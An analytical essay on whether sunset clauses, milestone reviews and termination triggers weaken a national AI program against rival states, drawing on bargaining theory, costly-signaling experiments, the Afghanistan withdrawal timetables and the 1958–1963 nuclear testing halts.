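# Whether a Built-In Way to Stop Weakens a National AI Program Against Its Rivals

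## What it means for a national AI program to be cancellable and credible

A national AI program, such as the US Genesis Mission, is a large effort that a government funds and directs to build or apply advanced artificial intelligence. A government that starts one also decides, explicitly or by default, how it can end. It may set an expiry date, make each year's funding depend on a review, or specify a danger that would force a halt. People disagree about whether such provisions weaken the program against rival states. Much of the theory they draw on comes from Cold War work on threats and promises.

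Suppose a government funds a program for five years. A panel reviews it every year, and the law requires all work to stop if the systems show a stated dangerous ability, such as copying themselves onto outside computers. People who understand this law correctly can still draw different conclusions from it. An official in a rival state might conclude that his country only needs to hold out for five years at most, or that this competitor would stop if it had a good reason. A manager at a chip company sees that the panel could end the program before she earns back the cost of a new factory. A senior researcher hesitates to move her family for a job that may last eighteen months, though she may also like an employer that has said in advance what it will not build.

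### Ways to end a program

Cancellability is how easily a government can end a program under rules it set at the start. A sunset is a date on which the program's authority or money runs out unless the government renews it. A milestone review is a scheduled point at which someone judges the results and decides whether to fund the next stage. A termination trigger is a condition, stated in advance, under which the program must stop. Companies can adopt triggers too, as Anthropic did when it pledged to pause under certain conditions. An off-ramp is a plan for slowing the program, trading it away in a negotiation, or closing it in an orderly way. The five-year program above has a sunset, reviews and a trigger but no off-ramp, because nobody has planned what happens to the staff, machines and contracts after a stop.

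A stop need not be final. A conditional halt, for example, lasts only while the rival also stops. How much the halt sets a program back depends largely on its restart time, which is how long the program needs to regain its former pace. That might be weeks if the team stays together but years if it scatters. A program can also slow down without stopping through pacing, the 2026 term for deliberately limiting how fast the capabilities of the most advanced AI systems grow.

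A program that can be stopped is not necessarily likely to be stopped. One with a strict trigger for stopping may have every party's support and run its full term because the danger never appears. Even a program with no ending clause can end in an ordinary budget round. The US Congress votes most research money one year at a time, and if it withholds the money, the program is over. A rival with competent analysts knows this. Since no democracy has an unstoppable program, the useful comparison is between a program with a written way to stop and the same program that only politics can stop.

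### Resolve and assurance

Credibility is how far others believe that a state will do what it says. A rival watching an AI program can believe or doubt two separate things. One is the state's resolve, its willingness to make sacrifices to continue when challenged. The other is its assurance, a promise not to harm or outpace the rival if the rival shows restraint.

The classic treatment of both is the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). It describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this and must either accept $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer gains by giving up some of his freedom, but only if the bet is visible to the seller and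 hard to undo. Schelling warned that any loophole the other side can see weakens a threat, and a sunset clause looks very much like such a loophole in a threat to continue a program.

The same essay applies the idea to promises. Corporations benefit from their legal "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because nobody could hold it to its word. A government whose law contains no way to halt its AI program would similarly struggle to make a rival a credible offer of mutual restraint.

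Schelling also advised tying such commitments to things the other side can observe, even when those only stand in for what both sides care about. A commitment to stop "before any training run above a stated size" might meet this standard, but "if it becomes dangerous" does not. He also advised splitting a large bargain into small steps to make it easier. For example, two people who each promise a million dollars to charity if the other gives too can pay in small alternating amounts, so that neither risks more than one payment. Milestone reviews could divide an AI program in the same way, with a chance at each stage to check whether the rival has held back.

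A decade later Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, argued that every coercive threat needs a matching assurance. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the person who stops will not be shot anyway. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, likewise hold that coercion is less likely to succeed if either the threat or the assurance is missing. Schelling added that pressure meant to make an adversary do something, rather than refrain from something, has to be able to stop when the adversary complies, because otherwise the adversary gains nothing by complying. A state that hopes its AI program will push a rival into negotiated limits therefore needs some way to stop the program.

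*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat more believable undermine the promise to withhold punishment. A government that signs contracts too expensive to break shows resolve, but it also tells its rival that restraint will go unrewarded. Assurance may be harder to convey than resolve. In a survey experiment on the US public, *Quick on the Draw* found that people saw the mobilization of a small part of an army as a credible sign of aggression but did not see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. Officials in a rival capital may not share that bias.

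In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) argues from the major Cold War crises that leaders avoid binding commitments because they fear being dragged into the wrong war and prefer to keep the option of backing out. If he is right, rivals have long been used to judging commitments that can be abandoned, and an AI program with an ending clause would not be unusual.

### Four kinds of costly signal

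A state can easily say things it doesn't mean, so rivals look for costly signals. These are acts that others believe because a state that did not mean them would find them too costly. The political scientist James Fearon described two kinds in 1997, sunk costs and tied hands. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more by distinguishing signals by when the state bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what it does afterwards.

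A state pays sunk costs at the start and cannot recover them, whatever it does later. An example is a large opening grant that universities keep even if the research program closes the next year. Tied hands cost nothing unless the state backs down, as when a contract obliges the government to pay its partner company a heavy penalty for early cancellation. Installment costs fall due in the future whether or not the state follows through, like a ten-year electricity contract that the government must honor even if the computers aren't running. Reducible costs also come at the start, but the state can offset them by following through. A government that builds its data center early gets the value back by continuing, because the later stages are now cheaper.

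Real acts usually mix these. Quek's example is a nuclear base in an allied country, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep an installment cost. He also points out that the state may stop paying installments, so they may need tied hands to back them up. A five-year program that depends on yearly budget votes has this weakness.

Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Everyone read that Country X was threatening war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly, and judged how likely X was to carry out its threat, on a scale from 0 to 6. Each comparison between two cost levels included 275 to 298 people.

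| Average credibility of the threat (0–6), from Quek | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Compared with a costless threat, the highest cost raised credibility by 0.85 points for sunk costs (p < 0.001), 0.46 for tied hands (p = 0.035) and 1.84 for reducible costs (p < 0.001). The rise of 0.35 for installment costs could be chance (p = 0.147). At the low cost, only reducible costs raised credibility, by 0.93 points (p < 0.001). The other three scores fell slightly, but this could be chance. Quek connects this to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. If so, a government that makes a modest gesture toward its AI program may gain no credibility from it, unless the gesture pays off when the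 program continues.

At a cost of zero, all four descriptions amount to the same empty threat, yet their scores range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone seems to have shifted the scores by more than a point. Reducible costs started with the lowest score and finished about level with tied hands. The experiment is therefore better evidence that small recoverable costs help than that they beat a penalty for backing down. It also tested only threats, not promises to hold back.

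An earlier result is less encouraging for governments that hope to gain credibility through sunk costs. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) ran three experiments and found that senders randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to pay sunk costs, but receivers did not yield as the senders expected. His later paper states this more strongly: receivers were equally likely to give way with or without the sunk cost. Among those who received a costless threat, 51% gave way in the online version and 56% in a laboratory at MIT.

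By contrast, *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament, found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how they judged resolve. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the Israeli politicians judged how resolved someone was, while Quek's receivers decided whether to back down, and a person can believe a threat and still refuse to yield to it.

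In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the four kinds of cost to a hypothetical US promise not to use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They think sunk and installment costs would be poor signals of restraint, since a state that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would willingly bear them to gain time. They find reducible costs more promising. For example, the United States could keep a large stock of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Even then, the gains from breaking the promise might far exceed the value of the chips.

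### The two arguments

The case against a built-in way to stop is that rivals may take it as a sign of doubt. A government determined to keep its program would not write in a way to end it. If legislators insisted on a sunset or a trigger, they probably had doubts, and the clause puts those doubts on public record. A rival can also exploit the clause by timing its pressure for the weeks before a review, or by trying to manufacture the incident that sets off the trigger. And since a legislature can cut off the money anyway, critics can say that the clause adds little real freedom while giving rivals dates to plan around.

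The risk of cancellation also affects the companies and researchers the program needs. A firm that must spend $100 million on equipment to earn $30 million a year makes $50 million over five years, but loses $10 million if a review ends the program after three. It will either stay away or demand a higher price. The best researchers have other offers, so they are the first to leave when the program seems at risk of failing a review. The program then performs worse, which makes a bad review more likely.

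The last part of the argument is that a rival may try to outlast the program, staying in the contest because it expects the program to end first. A rival that expects the program to continue indefinitely has some reason to settle, but one that knows when the program will close can refuse concessions, spend just enough to stay in the contest, and wait. Each partner or researcher who leaves shortens the wait the rival expects, so the three parts reinforce one another.

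Defenders of a built-in way to stop argue that the rival is racing mainly because it fears falling behind an opponent that will never slow down. If the program will continue whatever the rival does, the rival gains nothing from restraint and does best by moving fast. A visible, lawful way to stop changes that incentive, because the government can offer a conditional halt and the rival can see how it would work. A trigger written into law is more credible than a leader's promise because it also binds the next leader until someone publicly changes the law. Reviews give both sides regular dates to check on each other, and the option of ending the program gives the government something to bargain with.

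Defenders of a built-in way to stop can also dispute the claim that it shows weak resolve. A government that lists the conditions under which it will stop implies that it will continue through everything else, including cost overruns and bad press. Some researchers may also join only because the limits exist. And if the program can restart quickly, the government loses little by halting and can soon resume if the rival cheats, which gives the rival a reason to keep the agreement.

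## Waiting for an announced end date: the argument and the withdrawal from Afghanistan

A standard game theory model of a rival trying to outlast its opponent is the war of attrition. Two sides want the same prize, which goes to whichever stays in the contest longer. Each side takes losses every year it stays, and neither can recover them. The biologist John Maynard Smith devised the model for animals that display at each other until one walks away. If the opponent has the same chance of leaving each year, a side should stay as long as that chance, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds its losses from another year.

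### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A government runs an AI program that expires in five years unless the legislature renews it. A rival state can settle now, on terms that leave it no better or worse off, or it can keep racing and hope the program ends. Racing costs the rival 10 a year. If the program ends while the rival is still racing, the rival wins a lead worth 100. If the legislature renews the program, the rival gives up and loses what it has spent.

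Waiting the full five years costs 50 and the prize is 100, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of non-renewal is above 50%. If the rival puts that chance at 30%, its expected prize is 30, and it loses 20 on average by waiting from the start. But money already spent can't be recovered, so as the date approaches, the rival has only the cost of the remaining years to weigh against the expected prize.

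| Years left before expiry | Cost of waiting | Expected prize at a 30% chance | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 30 | −20 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | +20 |

A rival that would have settled in the first year therefore has good reason to wait in the last two. Because a fixed end date encourages waiting most as it approaches, a government that wants concessions should seek them early. The rival does best if it can sit out four years and return for the last one, though it may fall too far behind in the meantime.

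A program with no expiry date might have a 12% chance each year of losing its funding. Legislatures do end such programs, as the US Congress did with the American supersonic airliner in 1971. At 12% a year, the program lasts a little over eight years on average. A rival that waits until it ends loses about 83 by waiting and gets 100, for an average net gain of 17. Even a rival that will wait only five years gains about 8 on average, because the program has a 47% chance of ending in that time. So in this example, the program with the expiry date is harder to outlast than the one without.

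Whether the rival gains by waiting depends on how long it expects the program to survive, and small changes in that estimate can reverse the answer. In this example, the rival breaks even if the program has a 10% chance of ending each year. At 8%, the rival would wait more than twelve years on average and lose 25.

The effect of a sunset clause also depends on what it replaces. If the legislature adds an expiry date to a program that already faces a 12% risk of ending in every annual budget, the chance of it ending in the fifth year rises from 12% to 38%, which helps the rival. If the legislature instead pays out all five years of money at the start in exchange for an expiry date, the rival can't hope for the program to end before the fifth year.

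Critics of sunsets often have a simpler case in mind, in which everyone knows that the program will close on the stated date. The rival then gives up 50 to gain a guaranteed 100, and it would wait for any closing date less than ten years away. This argument is sound, but only if nobody expects the legislature to renew the program.

### When a follower gives up

Economists who study patents have modeled the opposite case, in which a competitor leaves because it is sure that the leader will stay. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that a small lead can be enough to cause this. In their simplest model, two firms look for the same invention, and one starts slightly earlier. A firm's chance of finding the invention at any moment rises with the time it has already spent on research. The race would be profitable for one firm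 alone, but both would expect to lose money if both stayed to the end.

Under these conditions the later firm drops out at once, however small the other's head start. If both kept going, the earlier firm would be the first to reach the point where staying is profitable even against a competitor. It would never leave after that, so the later firm, still facing a loss, would have to. Both firms can foresee this, so the later one leaves immediately to save its money.

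If a race between states worked like this, a government could discourage its rival by being certain to continue, and a built-in way to stop would remove that advantage. The rival would have a reason to stay in, because the leader might drop out for reasons unrelated to the race. This argument goes beyond the model, which has no legislature that can shut down the leading firm.

The result also depends on several assumptions, and Fudenberg and colleagues were mostly interested in what happens without them. One is that the follower cannot overtake the leader. In a second model, the research has two stages, and a follower that gets lucky in the first can jump ahead and push the leader out. Both firms may then compete for some time even though the race cannot be profitable for both.

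Another assumption is that each firm can see what the other is doing. In a third model, the firms learn about each other's effort one period late. Firms that are level race hard, at least near the finish. A firm one step behind may gamble on catching up, and a firm two steps behind quits. The shorter the delay, the smaller the gap that makes the follower quit. A more valuable patent widens that gap, because it keeps the follower trying over a longer stretch of the race. The simplest model also rules out returning after a pause and making binding promises to do research no matter what. If firms could make such promises, the later firm could commit first and drive out the leader.

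An AI race between states probably violates most of these assumptions. Governments hide their best work, a follower can overtake the leader by finding a better method, and the prize looks very large. Even a permanent program might therefore fail to discourage any rival, and in that case a sunset would remove less deterrence.

The assumption that matters most for policy is that racing cannot be worthwhile for both sides at once. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that if research is worthwhile for each firm whatever the other does, preemption is impossible. In the worked example, suppose the rival's program also yields 12 a year in better software, medicines and weapons. The rival now gains 2 a year by staying in instead of losing 10, so it will race whether the other program ends in five years or never. The end date may still affect what the rival demands in negotiations.

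### The deadlines in Afghanistan

American politicians have often argued that an enemy can outlast an opponent who announces an end date when discussing the war in Afghanistan, where the United States and its allies fought the Taliban, an Islamist insurgent movement, from 2001 to 2021. On December 1, 2009, President Barack Obama announced that he would send 30,000 more troops. His next sentence, according to ABC News' *Full Transcript* (2009), was "After 18 months, our troops will begin to come home." *Obama calls for another 30,000 U.S. troops in Afghanistan* (Garamone, 2009) reported that the withdrawal would begin in July 2011. Obama added that its pace would depend on conditions on the ground, a caveat that most news accounts omitted.

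According to MPR News' *Obama orders 30,000-troop increase for Afghanistan* (2009), Senator John McCain raised the objection with Obama the same evening, saying that a timetable would merely send the Taliban underground until the Americans began to leave. Obama defended the date as a way to make clear to the Afghan government and people that they would ultimately be responsible for their own country.

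A second date, the end of 2014, soon followed. Fetzer, Souza and colleagues (2021), in *Security Transitions*, trace it to the Afghan president, Hamid Karzai, who said in November 2009 that he wanted Afghan forces to take over completely by then. A year later, a joint Afghan-NATO board confirmed a schedule from 2011 to 2014. NATO said that each step would depend on conditions rather than dates, but Fetzer and colleagues doubt that the board kept to this, because its assessments stayed secret and Afghan politics influenced the order in which districts were handed over. The United States withdrew 10,000 troops in 2011 and planned to withdraw another 23,000 by the end of summer 2012, according to the White House's *Excerpts of the President's Address to the Nation from Afghanistan*.

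President Donald Trump dropped the dates in August 2017, when he promised that "conditions on the ground—not arbitrary timetables" would guide US strategy, but the change did not last long. The Afghanistan War Commission's *Second Interim Report* (2025), written for Congress, cites evidence that Trump's confidence in the plan had weakened by 2018. The United States then opened direct talks with the Taliban in Doha, without the Afghan government.

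The resulting agreement of February 29, 2020 brought back a timetable. According to Associated Press' *Read the full U.S.-Taliban peace deal* (2020), US forces would fall from about 13,000 to 8,600 within four to five months. The rest would leave within 14 months if the Taliban met certain counter-terrorism conditions, as judged by the United States. Central Florida Public Media's *U.S. signs peace deal with Taliban after nearly 2 decades of war* (2020) quoted an unnamed senior US official who called the timeline "aspirational" and "entirely conditions-based". The Commission describes the wider change in this period as a move from conditional presence to unconditional departure. The Afghan government collapsed in August 2021, during the final withdrawal.

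The outlasting argument fits this history, but so does the example of the program without an expiry date. People interviewed by the Afghanistan War Commission described how the US presence shrank between 2011 and 2017 while American officials professed a long-term commitment. Afghans, Pakistan and the Taliban all tried to work out which signal to believe. When Trump removed the dates, the Taliban still had good reason to think the Americans would leave eventually, and the Americans did. The Commission also heard that Obama's 18-month timetable sent mixed signals to different audiences and may have complicated the troop increase. These observations are preliminary, and the Commission expects to deliver its final report in August 2027.

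### Measuring the Taliban's response

Fetzer and colleagues' paper, which appeared in the *American Economic Review* a month before the collapse, is the closest thing to a statistical test of whether the Taliban waited. NATO forces gave up control of Afghanistan's districts in two steps. They first handed responsibility for security to Afghan forces, in five groups of districts between 2011 and 2014, but stayed nearby to support them. Later they closed their bases and left. The gap between the steps makes it possible to estimate the effect of each.

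The data cover 377 districts and include more than 200,000 military records of insurgent attacks from 2008 to 2014, as well as quarterly NATO surveys of about 370,000 Afghans from 2008 to 2016. To measure the effect of the handover, Fetzer and colleagues compared changes in violence in districts that Afghan forces had taken over with changes in districts where NATO was still in charge.

The effect of the departure was harder to isolate, because commanders could choose which bases to close first and may have chosen places that were becoming safer. A simple comparison shows no effect. The researchers therefore used only the variation in timing predicted by a district's distance from ten airfields that could take large cargo planes, a method that economists call an instrumental variable. Much of the heavy equipment had to leave through these airfields, so NATO tended to close remote bases first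 and the ones near the airfields last. Distance thus predicts when the troops left, for reasons unrelated to the local fighting.

At the handover, events with casualties fell by about 0.12 standard deviations, close-range attacks by 0.10 and roadside bombings by 0.075. After the troops left, all three measures rose by roughly 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, leaving violence about 0.3 standard deviations above its starting level. In a district with frequent attacks, this corresponds to about 13% fewer events with casualties after the handover and nearly twice as many once the bases closed.

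The surveys show the same reversal. The share of respondents who said security had improved rose by about 3 percentage points at the handover and fell by about 18 after the departure. The handover did not change their views on whether the Taliban controlled their area, which suggests the early calm had not altered the balance of power.

The estimates for the departure are imprecise. For events with casualties, the standard error is almost half the size of the effect, and the rise in close-range attacks is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fall at the handover is much more certain. It is also more interesting, because violence might rise after any army leaves, with or without a timetable.

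Fetzer and colleagues explain the pattern as "lying low", meaning that the Taliban held back so that NATO would leave. In their model, NATO doesn't know whether the local Taliban are strong or weak and judges from the number of attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that NATO thinks there is a 40% chance that they are strong. NATO would lose 60 by staying, and 100 if it left and a strong Taliban then launched an offensive. If it remains uncertain, it leaves, because its expected loss from leaving is 40, which is less than 60. If it knew that the Taliban were strong, it would stay. A strong Taliban group therefore behaves like a weak one until the troops have left and sending them back would be too politically damaging.

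Other explanations fit the evidence less well. If Afghan forces had been better at the job, or if the Taliban had struggled to recruit without foreigners to fight, violence should have stayed low after the bases closed, but it did not. The researchers also found no increase after the handover in how readily air support, medical evacuation or bomb clearance followed an attack, which counts against the idea that Afghan and NATO forces worked especially well together during the overlap.

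They conclude that their evidence corroborates the politicians' warning about insurgents who wait out a withdrawal, which goes somewhat further than the results allow. Their method compares districts with others in the same region at the same time, so it cannot detect a reaction that the whole region shared. It would have missed the change if every Taliban unit had stopped fighting the day after Obama's speech. The study shows how fighters responded to the local handover and departure, but it does not compare this withdrawal with one that had no schedule.

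Fetzer and colleagues note that two earlier withdrawals followed a similar course. Insurgent activity in Afghanistan declined after the Soviet Union published a timetable in 1988, and open attacks followed once its troops had gone. In Iraq, violence fell sharply after US forces handed over control in 2010 and flared up again after they left in December 2011. The Soviet case also gives one reason to doubt that the date was to blame, because the government the Soviets left behind survived for three more years and ran into its worst trouble when Soviet money stopped and it could no longer pay salaries.

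### Did the deadlines make the Afghan government prepare?

Obama defended the timetable by arguing that an allied government has little reason to build a competent army if it expects foreign troops to stay forever, and that an end date gives it one. The deadlines did shift work to Afghan forces. By the end of the transition, they carried out the vast majority of operations on their own, and after the handover slightly more people reported seeing the Afghan army in their village at least once a month.

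Fetzer and colleagues found that the handover made no measurable difference to whether people thought the Afghan army could manage without full international support, or whether they expected it to defeat the insurgents. After NATO left, the share who thought the army needed full support rose by about 10 percentage points. Congress had allocated $60.7 billion to train and arm the Afghan forces, but as many as a third of the troops left each year, and investigators found nonexistent soldiers on the payrolls. A deadline can make an ally take over a task sooner, but it can't fix the corruption that keeps the ally from doing it well. Another weakness of the Doha timetable as a spur to preparation was that the United States negotiated it without the Afghan government, which had to prepare.

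The 2009 date can also be defended on domestic grounds. MPR News reported a Gallup poll in which 35% of Americans approved of Obama's handling of the war and 55% disapproved. An open-ended troop increase might have lost political support sooner, and the Taliban could read the same polls. If so, the alternative to a commitment with a date was one that few people would have believed.

### From territory to technology

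The Taliban could wait without losing much, because fighters who stop attacking keep their weapons, and many had a refuge across the border in Pakistan. A state in a technology race falls behind if its researchers are idle, so to outlast another country's AI program it has to keep paying for chips, electricity and staff. In the worked example, a rival that pays 2 a year needs only a 10% chance of non-renewal to justify waiting five years, while one that pays 10 needs a 50% chance. Copying published results would lower the rival's costs, though probably not to the level of an insurgency in hiding.

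When a government ends an AI program, a rival may gain some time, but it doesn't take over the program's lead the way the Taliban could take the ground in a district after the last troops left. The program's discoveries remain, and its researchers and machines can move to private companies that are still competing. A technology race may also have an end point, and if the program reaches it in the fourth year, a rival that was waiting for the fifth has lost.

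The comparison with Afghanistan holds better for concealment than for waiting. NATO officials took the quiet after the handovers as a sign that Afghan forces were ready, and the Taliban benefited from that mistake. A milestone review of an AI program could go wrong in the same way if reviewers ask how close the rival is. The rival would then have a reason to publish less and hide its best systems, so that legislators decide the race is no longer urgent and let the program lapse. Reviewers can reduce this risk by judging the program mainly on its own results, which a rival cannot easily manipulate.

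## Reassurance through the ability to stop: the argument and the halts in nuclear testing

The argument for a visible way to stop assumes a rival that would rather not race but fears being the only side to hold back, unlike the rival in the war of attrition, which wants to win with as little loss as possible. Game theorists call this situation an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but lose it if one of them runs after a hare.

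### How much trust restraint requires

In an illustrative example, two states each choose whether to race or hold back. A state gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A state that trusts the other to hold back will hold back too, because 4 is better than 3. But if a state thinks the other is only 50% likely to hold back, it expects 2 from holding back and 2.5 from racing, so it races.

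More generally, if the rival puts that chance at p, restraint is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so restraint is better only if p is above 2/3.

Suppose the rival thinks it is equally likely to be facing either of two kinds of government. A restrained government has the payoffs above and will hold back. A dominance-seeking government prefers racing alone to mutual restraint, so it races whatever the rival does. The rival then learns that the government has written a stop clause into the law behind its AI program.

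A restrained government would adopt such a clause 90% of the time. A dominance-seeking one would adopt it 60% of the time, because the clause looks good abroad and the legislature can easily repeal it. Out of 100 governments, half of each kind, 45 restrained and 30 dominance-seeking ones would have the clause. A rival that sees the clause would therefore raise the probability it assigns to facing a restrained government from 50% to 60% (45 out of 75), which is too little to make it hold back. If the clause were so hard to undo that only 30% of dominance-seeking governments would accept it, that probability would rise to 75% (45 out of 60), and the rival would hold back.

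A clause that is easy to repeal therefore does little to reassure a rival. The less the rival trusts the government at the start, the more the clause has to discourage a government that is only pretending to be willing to stop.

| Rival's belief before it sees the clause | The clause persuades the rival only if fewer than this share of dominance-seeking governments would adopt it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 45% |
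| 1 in 3 | 22.5% |
| 1 in 5 | 11% |
| 1 in 10 | 5% |

A rival also learns from the lack of a clause. When the clause is hard to undo, only 5 of the 40 governments without one are restrained, so the rival's belief that such a government is restrained falls to 12.5%. If stop clauses became normal, a government that left one out might alarm its rivals more than it does today.

The example assumes that a restrained government always holds back, but such a government may be as afraid as its rival. If the rival is 75% sure that the government is restrained, but thinks a restrained government has only an 80% chance of holding back, then it sees a 60% chance that the government will hold back, and it races. Both sides need reassurance, and each needs to know that the other is reassured.

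Another way to get restraint is to reduce the harm from misplaced trust. If the rival could detect cheating early and restart its own program quickly, its payoff from holding back alone might be 1.5 instead of 0. Restraint would then be its better choice whenever p is above 1/3, and it would hold back even without a clause. If the government can restart quickly, however, it gives up less by halting. Even a dominance-seeking government might then halt, so the halt is weaker evidence that the government does not seek dominance.

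### Kydd and Osgood on small steps

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) found that trustworthy states can reassure each other with such signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks to cooperate. They usually are, because both kinds lose by being cheated, but only untrustworthy states give up a gain by not cheating.

In Kydd's model, two states meet twice, and the first meeting can have lower stakes than the second. If the first stakes are tiny, a dominance-seeking state cooperates in order to cheat later, when more is at stake. If they are very high, even a restrained state is afraid to cooperate. In a middle range, only restrained states cooperate, so they can recognize each other. He argued that such a range always exists, however low trust is at the start, though less trusting states need lower stakes in the first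 meeting.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums in a laboratory at Purdue University. The computer assigned each player one of the two sets of preferences, and each player learned that the chance of facing a restrained partner was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. The first-round stakes ranged from a fifth of the second-round stakes to double them.

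The mechanism worked, but more weakly than Kydd predicted. When the first round was nearly worthless, restrained players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so cooperation was weak evidence that a player was restrained. At the highest stakes they made nearly 85% of them, but few players risked cooperating. Pairs of restrained players did best at medium stakes, but even then they failed to cooperate in the second round 60–80% of the time when initial trust was low. The players were students playing for a dollar, not heads of government, but Yoder and Haynes had designed the experiment as an easy test for the theory.

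The psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a more practical version in 1962, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. A state announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule and invites the rival to respond however it chooses. The state continues for a while even without a response, keeps the means to defend itself, and takes larger steps once the rival reciprocates.

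The worked example shows why a series of steps might help. One easily repealed clause raises the rival's belief from 50% to 60%, and a second, equally weak step would raise it to 69%, just over the threshold. But this assumes that a dominance-seeking government decides separately whether to fake each step. If a government that fakes the first step will always fake the second, the second step doesn't raise the rival's belief any further.

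### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Nuclear testing is a useful comparison because the same countries stopped it several times under different rules. A test is also a distinct event that other countries can often detect, while progress inside a laboratory is hard to see.

According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it was unilaterally halting its tests, which put the US government under strong political pressure. The United States and Britain stopped testing on October 31. TIME reported that they committed to stop for one year, on several conditions, including that Western monitors detect no Soviet explosions. The Soviet Union, which had resumed testing that autumn, set off two more bombs in early November and then stopped. President Eisenhower let the halt stand despite those two explosions.

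The commitment became looser over time. In 1959 the United States and Britain extended it by two months, to December 31, and TIME reported a Soviet promise not to test until another country did. When the extension ran out, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume but promised to give notice first. France, which had not joined the halt, tested its first bomb in February 1960, which gave Moscow an excuse it could use later.

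Monitors could detect explosions in the atmosphere but often missed small ones underground, and nobody had the right to inspect test sites for signs of preparation. On September 1, 1961, the Soviet Union began a series of more than 40 tests in two months. In an address the following March, published as the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), President John F. Kennedy said that the Soviets had prepared secretly for many months while their diplomats negotiated in Geneva. The Soviet government cited the Berlin crisis to justify the tests. In a statement archived by The American Presidency Project, the United States called this a pretext, saying that Moscow had created the crisis itself.

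The Soviet Union gained from its surprise tests, though not decisively. Kennedy said that more than half of them served to develop new weapons. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe found that the Soviet Union was catching up in many areas, according to TIME. But Kennedy also said that the series had not given it nuclear superiority. He saw a greater danger in the possibility of another series two or three years later that built on the results while the United States refrained from testing.

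The United States resumed underground testing much faster than atmospheric testing. Kennedy authorized underground tests on September 5, and the first took place in Nevada ten days later, according to Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*. On November 2 he announced preparations for atmospheric tests, but Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Testing in Atmosphere with Medium-Sized Explosion* reports that the first took place only on April 25, 1962, near Christmas Island in the Pacific. That was almost eight months after the Soviet Union had resumed testing in the atmosphere.

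### Whether the halt weakened the American laboratories

Kennedy concluded that a democracy cannot pause a weapons program and stay ready to resume it. He argued that top scientists in a free society will not keep concentrating on an experiment that may never take place, and that large laboratories cannot stay on standby until another country breaks an agreement. His administration had studied this option and found it "impossible of execution". This is an early version of the claim that the mere possibility of a stop drives away talent.

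The record supports Kennedy only in part. Laboratories that could explode a device ten days after the order had not lost their basic skills. Atmospheric tests took longer, but they also required ships, aircraft and a base on a remote island. Kennedy gave no figures for scientists who had left, and he had reason to stress the damage because he was defending a decision he expected people in other countries to oppose.

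He complained more specifically that researchers had analyzed the 1958 data repeatedly and could learn nothing more without new tests. Any halt slows progress in this way, even if no researchers leave. The Soviet laboratories had stopped testing for just as long, but they resumed with dozens of tests ready because their government had told them to prepare. American laboratories could have prepared too, though probably not in secret, and open preparations would have made the US halt look less sincere.

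### Kennedy's pledge and the treaty of 1963

In the same address, Kennedy vowed never again to offer a moratorium without inspection, but fifteen months later he came close to doing so. At American University on June 10, 1963, he pledged that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and that it would not be the first to resume. He also announced talks in Moscow on a test ban treaty. According to an article from Harvard's Belfer Center, Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book and saw mistrust as a major obstacle to interests that the United States and the Soviet Union shared.

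The pledged halt was conditional and covered only tests that were easy to detect. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that aircraft and ground stations can collect far away, so neither side needed inspectors on the other's territory. The Soviet press printed the speech. In early July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty before the end of the month. They left out underground tests because the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three.

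Kennedy's pledge was a weak signal by the standards of the worked example. Both countries had completed large series of atmospheric tests in 1962, so a pause was a small sacrifice, and a government with aggressive plans might have made the same offer. Other events, above all the Cuban missile crisis eight months earlier, also pushed the two sides toward agreement. The pledge could succeed without much trust because the Soviet Union risked little by accepting it. The Soviets would have detected an American test at once and could have resumed their own.

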